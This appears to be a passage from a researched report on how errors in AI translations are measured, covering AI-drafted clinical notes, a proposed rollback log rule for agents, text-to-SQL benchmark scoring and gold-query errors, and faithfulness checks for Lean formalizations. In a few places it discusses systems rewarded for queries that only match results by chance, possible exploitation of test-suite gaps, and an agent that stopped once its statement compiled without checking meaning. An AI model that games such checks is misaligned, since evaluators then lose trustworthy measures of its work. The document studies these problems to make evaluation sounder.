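Hospitals have begun to collect the second kind of trace, because many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical center. A program aligned the two texts word by word and marked every insertion, deletion and replacement. The researchers grouped these changes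 into 713 edits and classified each under one or more subjects. Orders, tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medications in 27.3%.

Some of the changes seem to correct this kind of error, such as when clinicians changed the side of the body, the name of a drug or the type of scan. In one example from the paper, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). But other edits changed "right arm" to "R arm", or "due to" to "likely due to". Clinicians also added details that mattered in their specialty and turned long paragraphs into lists.

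An edit is therefore a much weaker sign of error than a retracted order. Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the consultations and no statements from the clinicians about what they had wanted, so they couldn't determine why a clinician had changed a draft or whether the draft had been wrong. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the 40.0% is a share of edits, not of drafts. Estimating an error rate from these edits would require interviews like Adelman's.

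Rephrased requests can reveal errors even in actions that nobody can undo. If a user asks a database for late orders and gets early ones, there is nothing to cancel, but they may ask again for "orders that arrived after the promised date". However, people also ask follow-up questions when the first answer was right, because they may want a narrower list or the first result may have given them a new idea. A program has to judge whether the second request means the same as the first, and a language model that makes this judgment can misread the requests just as the original model did.

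Software could instead ask users why they reversed something. Some hospitals let clinicians mark a cancelled order as "void" to show that it was a mistake. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed research on this and other methods. Between 70% and 93% of voided medication orders were errors, but in one set of orders the reason "wrong patient" was accurate only 48% of the time. A feedback button with a menu of reasons on an AI system could well have the same weakness, so that developers could trust a report that something had gone wrong more than the reason the user selected.

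### A log rule for AI agents

The hospital method suggests a rule for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. What follows is a proposal, and its time limits are only starting points. The software would flag an event when three things happen in order:

1. The agent carries out an action for a user, and the action passes every constraint check.
2. The user reverses the action within 10 minutes, or tells the agent to reverse it.
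3. Within the next 10 minutes, the user performs or requests an action of the same type, and it differs from the first in exactly one field.

In Mrs. Ortiz's case, the agent might order the right knee at 9:00, the clinician might cancel that order at 9:04, and an order for the left knee might follow at 9:05. Because the side changed, the software would classify the event as a possible wrong-side error. For an agent that sends payments, the changed field might be the recipient or the amount.

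As in Lambert's version, the rule should exclude an event if the original action reappears within 24 hours. Cases where the agent reverses its own action without hearing from the user belong in a separate count, since they show what the agent noticed rather than what the user did. Hospitals would also have to change a setting in the query that Spector and colleagues describe, which skips orders created by computers and so could miss every order from an AI agent.

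An AI agent's log can include the user's request, which an ordinary order log lacks. If the clinician first said "left knee" and the agent placed the order for the right knee, the agent made the mistake. If the clinician said "right knee" and later "sorry, left", either the clinician misspoke or the plan changed. Reviewers can distinguish these cases only if the log keeps both requests, the conversation around them, both actions in full, and whether the user or the agent took each step.

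Validation could follow Adelman's procedure, which used open-ended interviews within six hours and two independent judges. The judges would need to distinguish a wrong translation from a change of mind, new information, a bad plan, and two versions that suited the user equally well. Adelman's team aimed for a positive predictive value above 75%, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 70%, and estimated that this would take about 200 events per measure. The team interviewed whichever clinicians it could reach during business hours on weekdays. A random sample that included nights and weekends would be better, because people may make different mistakes when they are tired or short of help.

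This would show how many flagged events are real errors, but not how many errors the rule misses. To estimate the misses, researchers would also have to draw a random sample of unflagged actions and ask users whether each one was what they had wanted. If unnoticed errors were as rare as the wrong-patient orders at Montefiore, at 58 per 100,000, researchers would have to check about 17,000 actions to find ten errors. If one action in a hundred was wrong, about 1,000 would be enough.

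With both samples, a developer could estimate the true error rate as F × p / c, where F is the rate of flagged events, p is the positive predictive value, and c is the share of real errors that the rule flags. If the software flags 100 events per 100,000 actions and p is 0.76, the estimate is 152 errors per 100,000 actions when the rule flags half of the errors, and 760 when it flags a tenth. The developer would need a separate estimate of c for each version of the agent. For example, if an update gave users a clearer summary of each action, they could undo more of the agent's mistakes even if it made no more than before.

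## How do researchers test whether a translated query means what was asked?

With the hospital methods, researchers infer an error from what a clinician did next. Researchers who test text-to-SQL systems have an easier starting point, because they choose the requests and can write the correct translations in advance. Text-to-SQL is the branch of semantic parsing in which a system reads a question and a description of a database, then writes a query in SQL. A text-to-SQL benchmark pairs each question with a gold query, which a person wrote as the correct translation. Researchers then need a way to decide whether the system's query means the same thing as the gold query.

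### Two ways to score a query

Suppose a shop records its sales in a table called "orders", and someone asks, "How many customers bought something in May?" The gold query is:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders WHERE month = 'May'
```

The word DISTINCT makes the database count each customer once, however many orders they placed.

One classic score, exact match, compares the text of the two queries. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines it as the share of questions for which the system's query is identical to the gold query. It points out that a correct query gets zero if it merely lists its conditions in a different order. In the shop example, a system might list the distinct customers first and then count the list:

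```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM
  (SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM orders WHERE month = 'May')
```

This returns the right number as long as every order has a customer ID, but exact match rejects it.

Spider, a widely used benchmark, adopted a more lenient version, exact set match, which splits the generated and gold queries into clauses and ignores their order. It still rejects some correct queries, such as one that selects the latest date directly when the gold query sorts the dates and takes the first. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, applied exact set match to 21 systems. The false negative rate (correct queries marked wrong) was 2.6% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

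The other classic score runs both queries on the benchmark's database and compares the results. A query's result is its denotation, and the share of questions on which the results match is the execution accuracy. This score accepts the rewritten query above, but it can also accept a query that counts orders instead of customers:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE month = 'May'
```

Whether the comparison catches the mistake depends on the data. In this table, each customer bought something only once in May:

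| order_id | customer_id | month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | May |
| 2 | 23 | May |
| 3 | 31 | May |
| 4 | 17 | June |

Both queries return 3, so the wrong one passes. In the next table, customer 17 bought something twice in May:

| order_id | customer_id | month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | May |
| 2 | 23 | May |
| 3 | 17 | May |
| 4 | 31 | June |

Now the gold query returns 2 and the other returns 3, so the wrong one fails.

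A missing condition can go undetected in the same way. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes a query that should select employees with salaries above 50,000 but omits that condition. The query still passes if all the relevant employees in the test data earn more than that. Sparse data are a particular problem because any two queries match if both return nothing.

Correct queries can also fail a comparison of results. *Taming SQL Complexity* notes that a result may differ from the gold result in ways that don't matter to the user, such as a column name. The problem is much worse for queries that call an AI model as they run, probably because the model's output can vary. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) found that only 36.0% of correct queries of this kind passed the execution accuracy test on one database system, and 25.0% on another.

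### Invented tables

A spurious program returns the right result without computing what was asked. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) gives an example using an Olympic medal table. The question is how many nations won more than ten silver medals, and the answer is five. A program that looks up Japan's rank also returns five, because Japan came fifth.

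Spurious programs first became a serious problem in training. Gold queries are expensive to write, so researchers trained many systems on only questions and answers, and the software had to search for programs that produced each answer. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) found about 25,000 such programs for the average question about a Wikipedia table. On average, only about 3,000 of these matched the question's meaning, and many of those were different ways to compute the same thing.

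To remove the spurious ones, Pasupat and Liang tested the programs on altered tables, which they called fictitious worlds:

1. The software makes 30 new versions of the table by drawing new values for each column from the values already in it.
2. It runs every candidate program on all 30 tables and groups the programs that always agree with one another.
3. It picks the five tables that best separate the groups.
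4. Crowd workers answer the original question for those five tables.
5. The software keeps only the programs that give the workers' answers.

One of the questions was "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" In the original table of an athlete's results, the answer was Thailand. A program that wrongly looked for the first-place finish with the longest time also returned Thailand. In one of the invented tables, the last first-place finish was in China and the one with the longest time was in Germany, so the wrong program gave a different answer from the correct one.

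The third step saves the workers' time, because some tables are much more informative than others. If Q is the set of groups and F(t) is the set of groups that give the answer t, the software looks for tables that minimize

(1/|Q|) × Σ |F(t)| log |F(t)|,

where the sum runs over all the answers. This measures how much uncertainty will remain, on average, once the workers have answered. Suppose there are eight groups. If they all give the same answer on a table, that table is useless, and the formula (with logarithms to base 2) gives 3 bits. If they split into four pairs with different answers, the workers' answer leaves only two groups, and the formula gives 1 bit.

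Pasupat and Liang ruled out 92.1% of spurious programs using the crowd workers' answers, and 98.3% using answers from correct programs they had written themselves. The crowd's answers also eliminated the correct programs for 9% of the questions and left no program at all for 11.3%. Some workers had made mistakes, some had read the question differently, and some of the invented tables made no sense (for example, a person died before being born). Tolerating one disagreement per program reduced the share of questions left with no program to 3%, but the method then ruled out only 78% of the spurious programs.

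Lee and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with software that runs the candidate programs on many other tables and discards those whose results differ most from the majority. This is cheaper, but it assumes that the correct meaning is the most common one among the candidates. If most candidates count orders instead of customers, the software will favor the wrong ones.

Researchers also use extra worlds to score finished systems. In one benchmark, a program must judge whether a sentence such as "There is a yellow object above a black object" is true of an image. A program that guesses at random will be right about half the time on a single image, but if tested on four, it will get them all right only about one time in sixteen. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) reported that their best system judged 89.5% of individual images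 correctly in one test set, but got all four images right for only 74.0% of the sentences.

### A compact set of databases

Zhong and colleagues turned the same idea into a practical test for text-to-SQL. Because they had gold queries, a computer could work out the right answer for any invented database, and they didn't need crowd workers. Their algorithm looks for a small set of databases that is likely to expose wrong queries:

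1. Make many slightly altered copies of the gold query, called neighbors. Each one has a single change, such as a number raised by one, ">" in place of "≥", a different column, or a missing piece.
2. Fill a database with random values that respect the type of each column and the links between tables. Mix in values from the gold query and others close to them.
3. Keep the database if it separates the gold query from a neighbor that none of the databases kept so far can separate from it.
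4. Repeat with new random databases, 1,000 in all.

A system's query passes if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database in the final set, which the researchers call a test suite. In the shop example, deleting DISTINCT from the gold query produces a neighbor. To distinguish the two queries, the algorithm must keep a database in which somebody bought twice in May. A system that leaves out DISTINCT will also fail on that database.

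The researchers built test suites for 1,034 Spider questions. Each gold query, the reference answer to a question, had an average of 94 neighbors, which are slightly altered versions of it. An average of 42 databases was enough to distinguish the gold query from almost all of them. The original Spider databases failed to distinguish about 5% of the neighbors from the gold query. The 1,000 random databases failed on less than 1%, and most of those neighbors were equivalent to the gold query.

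They then used the suites to check how many wrong queries Spider's original databases had let through. Across the 21 systems, the false positive rate averaged 6.5% and reached 9.0% at worst. For the hardest group of questions, it averaged 11.0%. They also examined 100 queries that exact set match had rejected and the test suite had accepted, and all 100 were correct.

A test suite can still miss a difference that appears only in unusual data. For example, the gold query might count dogs younger than the average age, while a system's query also counts dogs of exactly the average age. The results differ only if the database contains a dog of exactly that age, and random databases rarely do. Zhong and colleagues never saw a system exploit such a gap, but they warned that systems might do so once researchers began to optimize them for the test.

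Random data can also make the test too strict. In a basketball database, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" mean the same thing, but a random database may contain a game that team A won with fewer points. The test suite would then reject a correct query because of an impossible game.

### Searching for a counterexample

No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they return the same results on all possible databases. But as *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) points out, a single database on which the results differ is enough to prove that two queries are not equivalent. Newer tools search for such a counterexample systematically instead of relying on random databases.

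The usual approach limits the number of rows in each table and treats their values as unknowns. The tool translates both queries into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for values that make the results differ. If the shop's tables can have only one row, and every order must have a customer, the two counts always agree. If they can have two rows, the solver can find a case where the same customer placed two May orders, and the queries return 2 and 1. When a search finds no difference, the queries may still differ on a larger database.

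Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, ran such a search on the output of ten systems. They used BIRD, a benchmark with over 12,500 questions on 95 databases, according to Google Cloud. For the queries that had passed BIRD's own test on 1,533 development questions, they looked for counterexamples with up to five rows per table. When the tool could find a counterexample, it took less than four seconds on average. The systems' scores fell by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. The leading system fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, which put it in fourth place. Of its queries that had passed, 207 (about 19%) returned a different result from the gold query on some database.

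Result matching is also unreliable as a training signal. In reinforcement learning for text-to-SQL, a model writes queries and is rewarded when the result matches that of the gold query. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) ran the rewarded queries through an equivalence checker and found that an average of 32.8% were not equivalent to the gold query. In one case, the gold query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The model was rewarded because the customer in the database had never ordered more than one item at a time, so both queries returned the same result.

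Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, made the search faster and extended it to more of SQL. They represent each query as a function f(t), the number of times row t appears in the result. The solver then looks for a row with f₁(t) ≠ f₂(t). In their example, the first query lists hotels with fewer than four stars and then all hotels that cost less than 500, while the second lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. A three-star hotel that costs 400 appears twice in the first result and once in the second. The tool handled all 997 pairs of queries the team derived from Spider, including 271 pairs that weren't equivalent. The best earlier tool handled 716.

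Proving that two queries always agree takes a different kind of tool, such as the proof checker Lean, which Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026) use in *SeQLean*. Their software lets users state facts about the data, such as that an order's total equals its quantity times its price. This addresses the basketball problem, because a user can rule out games that the higher-scoring team lost. However, the software doesn't distinguish duplicate rows.

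Gadgil and colleagues also propose using their tool when there is no gold query, as when a real user asks a new question. A model translates the question twice, and the tool tries to prove that the two queries are equivalent. The researchers argue that two wrong translations are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. That assumption seems less safe when one model writes both, because a single misreading could affect both. In the shop example, COUNT(\*) and COUNT(order_id) both count orders, and they are equivalent if every order has a number.

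### When the gold query is wrong

Every method that uses a gold query assumes that the gold query is right. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the leading system's query passed BIRD's test but gave a different result from the gold query on another database. The system was at fault in only 26%. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the gold query was wrong. They also found 36 questions on which all ten systems passed BIRD's test but gave different results from the gold query on other databases. The gold query was at fault in 31 of these, and the systems in only two.

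Jin and Zhu (2026) carried out a larger audit in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. It covered BIRD Mini-Dev (a selection of BIRD's development questions) and the 121 questions with published gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. An AI reviewer called SAR-Agent first examined each question, running small queries against the database to test one assumption at a time, and then wrote a report. Human experts checked every problem it reported and looked for similar ones in other questions. For BIRD, the audit also included errors from an earlier audit by a company called Arcwise.

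They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider questions (62.8%). They sorted these into four patterns, and some questions had more than one:

| Error pattern | Example from BIRD | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't follow the logic of the question | It includes the end points of a range that the question excludes | 77 | 37 |
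| The query misunderstands the data | It looks for people who edited a post instead of the post's owner | 152 | 44 |
| The query or its notes rely on wrong domain knowledge | A note equates "K-12" with grades 1 to 12, but K-12 includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

One of the Spider questions asks for a summary of the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The gold query passes the coordinates to a database function in that order, but the function takes the longitude first, so the query searches for weather in northwestern Ukraine. Both numbers are valid as either latitude or longitude, so neither a range check nor the database would reject the query.

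Another four Spider queries were supposed to cover a period up to the end of a given date. The database converted that date to midnight at the start of the day, so the queries left out almost all of the last day. These errors are silent, and experienced people made them while writing a test of whether machines make such mistakes. The Spider 2.0 team had already corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second.

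The audit probably missed some errors. Human experts confirmed 83% of SAR-Agent's reports on BIRD and 89% on Spider. SAR-Agent had also found 138 of the 161 errors (85.7%) on Arcwise's list, at $0.44 per question. But Zhu and Choi used the same kind of reviewer on BIRD's training questions, and experts then checked each question independently in two to four rounds. After those checks, 61.1% of the questions turned out to contain at least one error. The reviewer had found only 24.5% of these questions, although 90.6% of its reports were correct.

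To see how much these errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu took a random sample of 100 BIRD development questions, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both versions. In six cases, they also had to change the database so that a wrong query would return a wrong result. One question asked for the slowest third lap in a Grand Prix, and the gold query sorted the lap times as text. That works as long as every lap takes less than ten minutes. They added a lap of just over 11 minutes, which text sorting ranks as faster than a lap of one minute.

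The corrections changed the systems' scores by between −7% and +31% in relative terms, and moved some systems up or down the ranking by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. On 12 questions, correcting the gold query alone changed CHESS's mark from wrong to right. In five of these, CHESS had counted correctly but lost points because the annotators had left DISTINCT out of a COUNT. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake as the annotators on two questions, and lost those points once the gold queries were corrected.

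The ranking on the original sample closely matched the ranking on the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match). Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected sample was only 0.32, too low to rule out chance with 16 systems. Each of the 100 questions in the sample is worth one percentage point, so small differences in rank mean little in either version, but CHESS's gain of 19 points is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

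### Questions with more than one right answer

Correcting the gold query doesn't help if the question has several reasonable readings. Klopfenstein and colleagues discuss a BIRD question about how many male patients had tests between 1995 and 1997, were diagnosed with Behçet's disease and did not stay in the hospital. One query counts examinations and another counts patients, and both return 2 on BIRD's database. The team considers both defensible, since a hospital might count examinations to measure its workload. But the question refers to "patients", so another reviewer could reasonably call the count of examinations an error, which means that the share of a benchmark's questions judged ambiguous depends partly on the reviewer.

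BIRD attaches notes to its questions to reduce ambiguity, though real users don't always explain their terms so carefully. One note says that a sodium-free recipe has a sodium value of zero. A model trained by Zhu and Choi instead counted recipes with a value below 5, which is a plausible definition but not the one in the note.

Some questions have many right answers even when their meaning is clear. If someone asks for any two papers by a certain author, a system can choose any pair, but comparing its result with one gold pair will reject most correct answers. For such questions, Zhu and Choi changed the gold query to return all the author's papers, and they accept any result that contains the right number of them. Where the question asks for a particular order, they compare the results row by row. As a more general remedy, Zhong and colleagues suggested collecting several gold queries for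 each question. If someone asks who the oldest person is, one gold query could return the name and another the name and age.

*BIRD-INTERACT*, a benchmark of 600 tasks that include ambiguous requests and follow-up questions, lets a system ask a simulated user what they meant before it writes its query. Test cases then check what the query does. This comes closer to checking the query against what a person would say they meant if shown the alternatives. But the test cases have to fix the intended reading in advance, so they can't represent a user who had no view until the system asked.

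### What leaderboard scores can show

In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 led the BIRD leaderboard with an execution accuracy of 80.04%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh scored about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Human data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD's website.

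A system that scores 80% may not have gotten 80% of its queries right, because a wrong query can happen to match the gold result on one database, and a correct query can be marked wrong when the gold query is flawed. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Two things could explain how a system scores 80% if more than half of BIRD's questions contain errors. The leaderboard uses a separate, hidden test set, which may be cleaner than the sets that researchers have audited, and a flawed gold query can still return the right result on the data at hand.

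A system may also have learned to make the annotators' mistakes. Zhu and Choi trained a model on BIRD's uncorrected training questions and then gave it 30 problems that required DISTINCT. The model used it correctly in only five. If the test set contains the same kind of mistake, this habit will raise a system's score while making it less useful to anyone who wants to know how many customers the shop had.

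Corrected benchmarks give a better idea of what systems can do. Zhu and Choi trained an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on 2,500 corrected questions, and partly replaced result matching with an equivalence check. The model scored 93.8% on a fully corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, and 91.4% on a version with corrected gold queries but the original flawed questions and notes. They describe this as human-level accuracy, but the human score comes from BIRD's original test set, and nobody has reported how people would do on the corrected questions. If flawed gold queries lowered CHESS's score so much, they may have lowered the engineers' and students' scores too.

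## How often does a statement accepted by a proof checker say the wrong thing?

When a database query fails a test, researchers may have to work out whether the query, the gold answer or the test data was at fault. Translation errors are easier to isolate in mathematics, because a proof checker can settle almost everything except the translation. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is proved exactly as written in Lean. But the kernel doesn't have the mathematician's original sentence, so it can't check whether the theorem matches what they meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, note that people must verify the original problem and its translation by other means.

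A system can translate a theorem into Lean without proving it by writing the statement and putting the word "sorry" where the proof would go. Lean then checks only that the statement is well formed, for example that every name exists and every type fits. A statement that passes is said to compile.

### A theorem that lost a hypothesis

One algebra exercise concerns a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices (square tables of numbers). G is a matrix group, so it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each one. Students have to prove that G contains the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. An AI system's translation amounts to this:

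```
theorem identity_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (nonempty : G.Nonempty)
    (products : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
    (inverses : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

It looks like a word-for-word copy, but it is false. The 1 × 1 case shows why, since those matrices are just numbers. In ordinary mathematics zero has no inverse, so it can't belong to such a group. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, assigns an inverse to every matrix and uses 0 where no real inverse exists. The set containing only 0 therefore meets all three conditions, because 0 × 0 = 0 and the "inverse" of 0 is 0, yet it doesn't contain 1. The translation lost the hypothesis that every matrix in G has a true inverse, which the words "matrix group" had implied. One more line repairs it:

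```
    (invertible : ∀ A, A ∈ G → IsUnit A)
```

Three human reviewers gave the faulty version 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, so one of them saw nothing wrong with it.

A missing hypothesis doesn't always make a theorem false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a textbook exercise about finite-dimensional spaces whose Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". They call that condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions if one assumes the axiom of choice, as Mathlib does. The Lean version is therefore true, and stronger than the textbook's. Other translations are too weak. One includes the inequality to be proved but omits the second half of the problem, determining when the two sides are equal.

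### 227 textbook statements

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems make such mistakes. They used 227 statements from four university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, and a theorem can have several good translations, so there was no reference translation to compare against. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

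The team's own agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Mathlib and the web, get a first draft from a specialized model, and test its work in Lean. It produced 198 statements that compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%), a gap of 67 statements, or 29.5 percentage points.

Three reviewers, who couldn't see the judges' grades, scored all 67. By majority vote, they found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful, which confirms 23.8 of the 29.5 points as translation errors. One expert also scored 70 of the accepted statements and disagreed with the judges on three. Based on both audits, about 30% of the agent's compiling statements differed in meaning from the textbook.

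In one of the confirmed errors, the theorem requires a certain function to turn every loop in a region of the plane into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version requires only that *some* loop can shrink to a point. A loop that stays at one point always can, so the condition excludes nothing.

The judges also did well on another company's system. Zhang and colleagues ran Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, on 60 randomly chosen statements. The judges' verdicts matched the reviewers' majority on 54 of the 59 results they received (91.5%, 95% confidence interval about 82% to 96%).

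The human verdicts are uncertain. Two of the three reviewers co-wrote the paper, and on rejected statements any two reviewers agreed only about 70% to 75% of the time. Checks in Lean later showed that the majority had approved at least three unfaithful statements. One omitted the condition a ≤ b and was false without it.

Seven systems that translated each statement in a single attempt had smaller gaps, from 1.3 to 21.2 points. But a system whose translations rarely compile can't have a large gap. Kimina-Prover's gap was 6.5 points, but only 24 of its translations compiled, and two newer models later classified 14 of those as wrong.

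Older, smaller models do much worse on graduate-level mathematics. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on material from 103 graduate textbooks. The best one translated 9.8% of theorem statements correctly. Another model had the most translations that compiled, at 27.3% of statements, but only 8.4% of those were faithful. These figures rely on an automatic judge, and they are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

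### What compiler feedback changed

Zhang and colleagues also ran their agent with every combination of its three tools. The table shows how many of the 227 statements compiled and how many the judges accepted, with and without feedback from Lean.

| Other tools | Compiled, no feedback | Accepted, no feedback | Compiled, with feedback | Accepted, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 203 | 127 |
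| First draft | 65 | 56 | 207 | 122 |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 189 | 132 |
| Both | 121 | 84 | 198 | 131 |

On average, feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points and the share that also passed the judges' test of meaning by 27.2 points. The other 22.1 points, nearly half of the gain in compiling, were statements that failed that test.

In the first row, feedback reduced the number of statements that failed to compile from 173 to 24, but silent failures, which compiled but failed the judges, rose from 9 to 76. Only eight statements that the judges had accepted without feedback were no longer accepted when the agent had feedback. Feedback mostly turned compilation failures, which are easy to notice, into good translations or silent failures.

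The design of the agent helps explain this. A run ended as soon as the statement compiled in Lean. The agent also had instructions to check the meaning, but nothing enforced them. Among runs with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the statements that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Some of that decline must come from the difficulty of the statements, since hard ones need more attempts, but a long run of repairs is still a useful warning that the statement may be wrong.

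Search made the agent's failures easier to see because more of them were compile errors. When the agent already had feedback but no first draft, adding search cut the number of statements that compiled but were rejected by the judges from 76 to 57. Five more statements passed the judges and 14 more failed to compile. These are net changes; 30 statements became acceptable and 25 stopped being acceptable.

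### When the judge is weaker than the translator

In October 2026 the team tested two models released after GPT-5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each translated every statement in a single attempt, without tools. They compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, more than the agent had. GPT-5.2, this time as the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each model. It had accepted 20.7% of its own single-attempt translations. (The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training.)

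That left 54 compiling statements that GPT-5.2 rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each one with access to Lean, and another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked its findings. They classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors, one by GPT-6 Astra and three by Opus. They attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to faulty statements in the benchmark, and 7 to both.

One weakness of the review is that Opus checked its own translations. It also missed 10 of the 57 errors in statements that humans had already labeled. But part of the result doesn't depend on any reviewer. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other model, and Lean proved nine of these pairs equivalent. One pair was identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 gave one copy 10 points and the other 2.

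A judge's rejections mean less when the system it judges makes fewer mistakes. Let e be the share of a system's compiling statements that are wrong, f the share of correct statements that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

The share of a judge's rejections that are real errors is its positive predictive value, which hospital researchers also calculate for retracted orders. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct statements and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If a system produces 1,000 statements and 300 are wrong, the judge rejects 270 wrong statements and 70 correct ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If a better system gets only 10 of 1,000 wrong, the same judge rejects 9 wrong statements and 99 correct ones, and the share falls to 8%.

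Someone who investigates this judge's alarms about the better system will find 11 false alarms for every real error, and may start dismissing them, as doctors do with drug alerts. Developers who used the judge's grades to train the better system could mostly be teaching it the judge's preferences. The grades could still rank systems correctly if the judge treated all the systems alike.

The number of wrong statements a weak judge accepts is harder to estimate. In the example, only one of the 892 statements it accepts is wrong, but that assumes the judge still catches 90% of errors. A stronger system's remaining mistakes may be the ones a weaker judge can't recognize. The errors found so far amount to 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling statements and 1.4% of Opus's, but the true rates could be higher because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

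The simplest remedies helped little. When the team counted only statements that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also rejected, the share that were real errors rose from 7% to 12%. When it had GPT-5.2 grade each rejected statement five more times, 37 of the 50 false alarms remained, and the majority vote approved two of the four real errors. Showing the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions didn't help it recognize faithful translations either. Judging is probably less reliable on harder material. Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 judged 80% of graduate-level theorem statements correctly. CriticLean, a specialized judge, got 75% right, down from 86.4% on an earlier benchmark.

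Some of the disputed statements were false in the textbook. One topology exercise fails if one of two spaces is empty, a case the author presumably overlooked. GPT-6 Astra translated it literally, while Opus added the condition that makes it true. GPT-5.2 gave the literal version 10 points and rejected the repair, but did the reverse on another false statement. The repair is better for someone who wants the theorem the author intended, but someone checking the textbook for mistakes needs the literal version.

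### Proving that two statements agree

Lean can do part of the judge's work if a trusted translation already exists. A method called BEq searches for proofs that each of two statements implies the other. Zhang and colleagues used BEq to compare 40 translations that their expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same theorems. It certified 113 of 183 pairs as equivalent, including 67 pairs written in different ways. The other 70 remain undecided, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the statements differ.

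Logical equivalence also doesn't guarantee that two statements mean the same thing. Any two proved theorems imply each other, since one can prove the second without using the first, so a theorem about triangles is equivalent to one about prime numbers. BEq therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. Zhang and colleagues still treat such a certificate only as support for a translation and don't claim that it settles the meaning.

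*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a test that needs no trusted translation. A model reads the original sentence and writes further claims, some that should follow from it and some that should imply it. Software translates these into Lean and checks whether the candidate relates to them as expected. The method caught 89.6% of altered statements, compared with 63.3% for a language model judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of good ones. But if the model misreads the sentence, its test claims may repeat the mistake. The logical problem also applies here, because a true theorem implies every other true theorem, so the result depends partly on which proofs the software can find within its 30-second limit.

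### Misstated problems that people had reviewed

Human experts also mistranslate mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. Contributors have found and fixed 291 that didn't say what they should:

| Kind of mistake | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translation misstates or omits part of the source | 140 | A missing hypothesis makes the statement false |
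| The translator overlooks how Lean represents something | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" includes the endless zeros above a polynomial's highest power |
| The source relies on an unstated convention | 23 | The author means "for large enough N" but doesn't write it |
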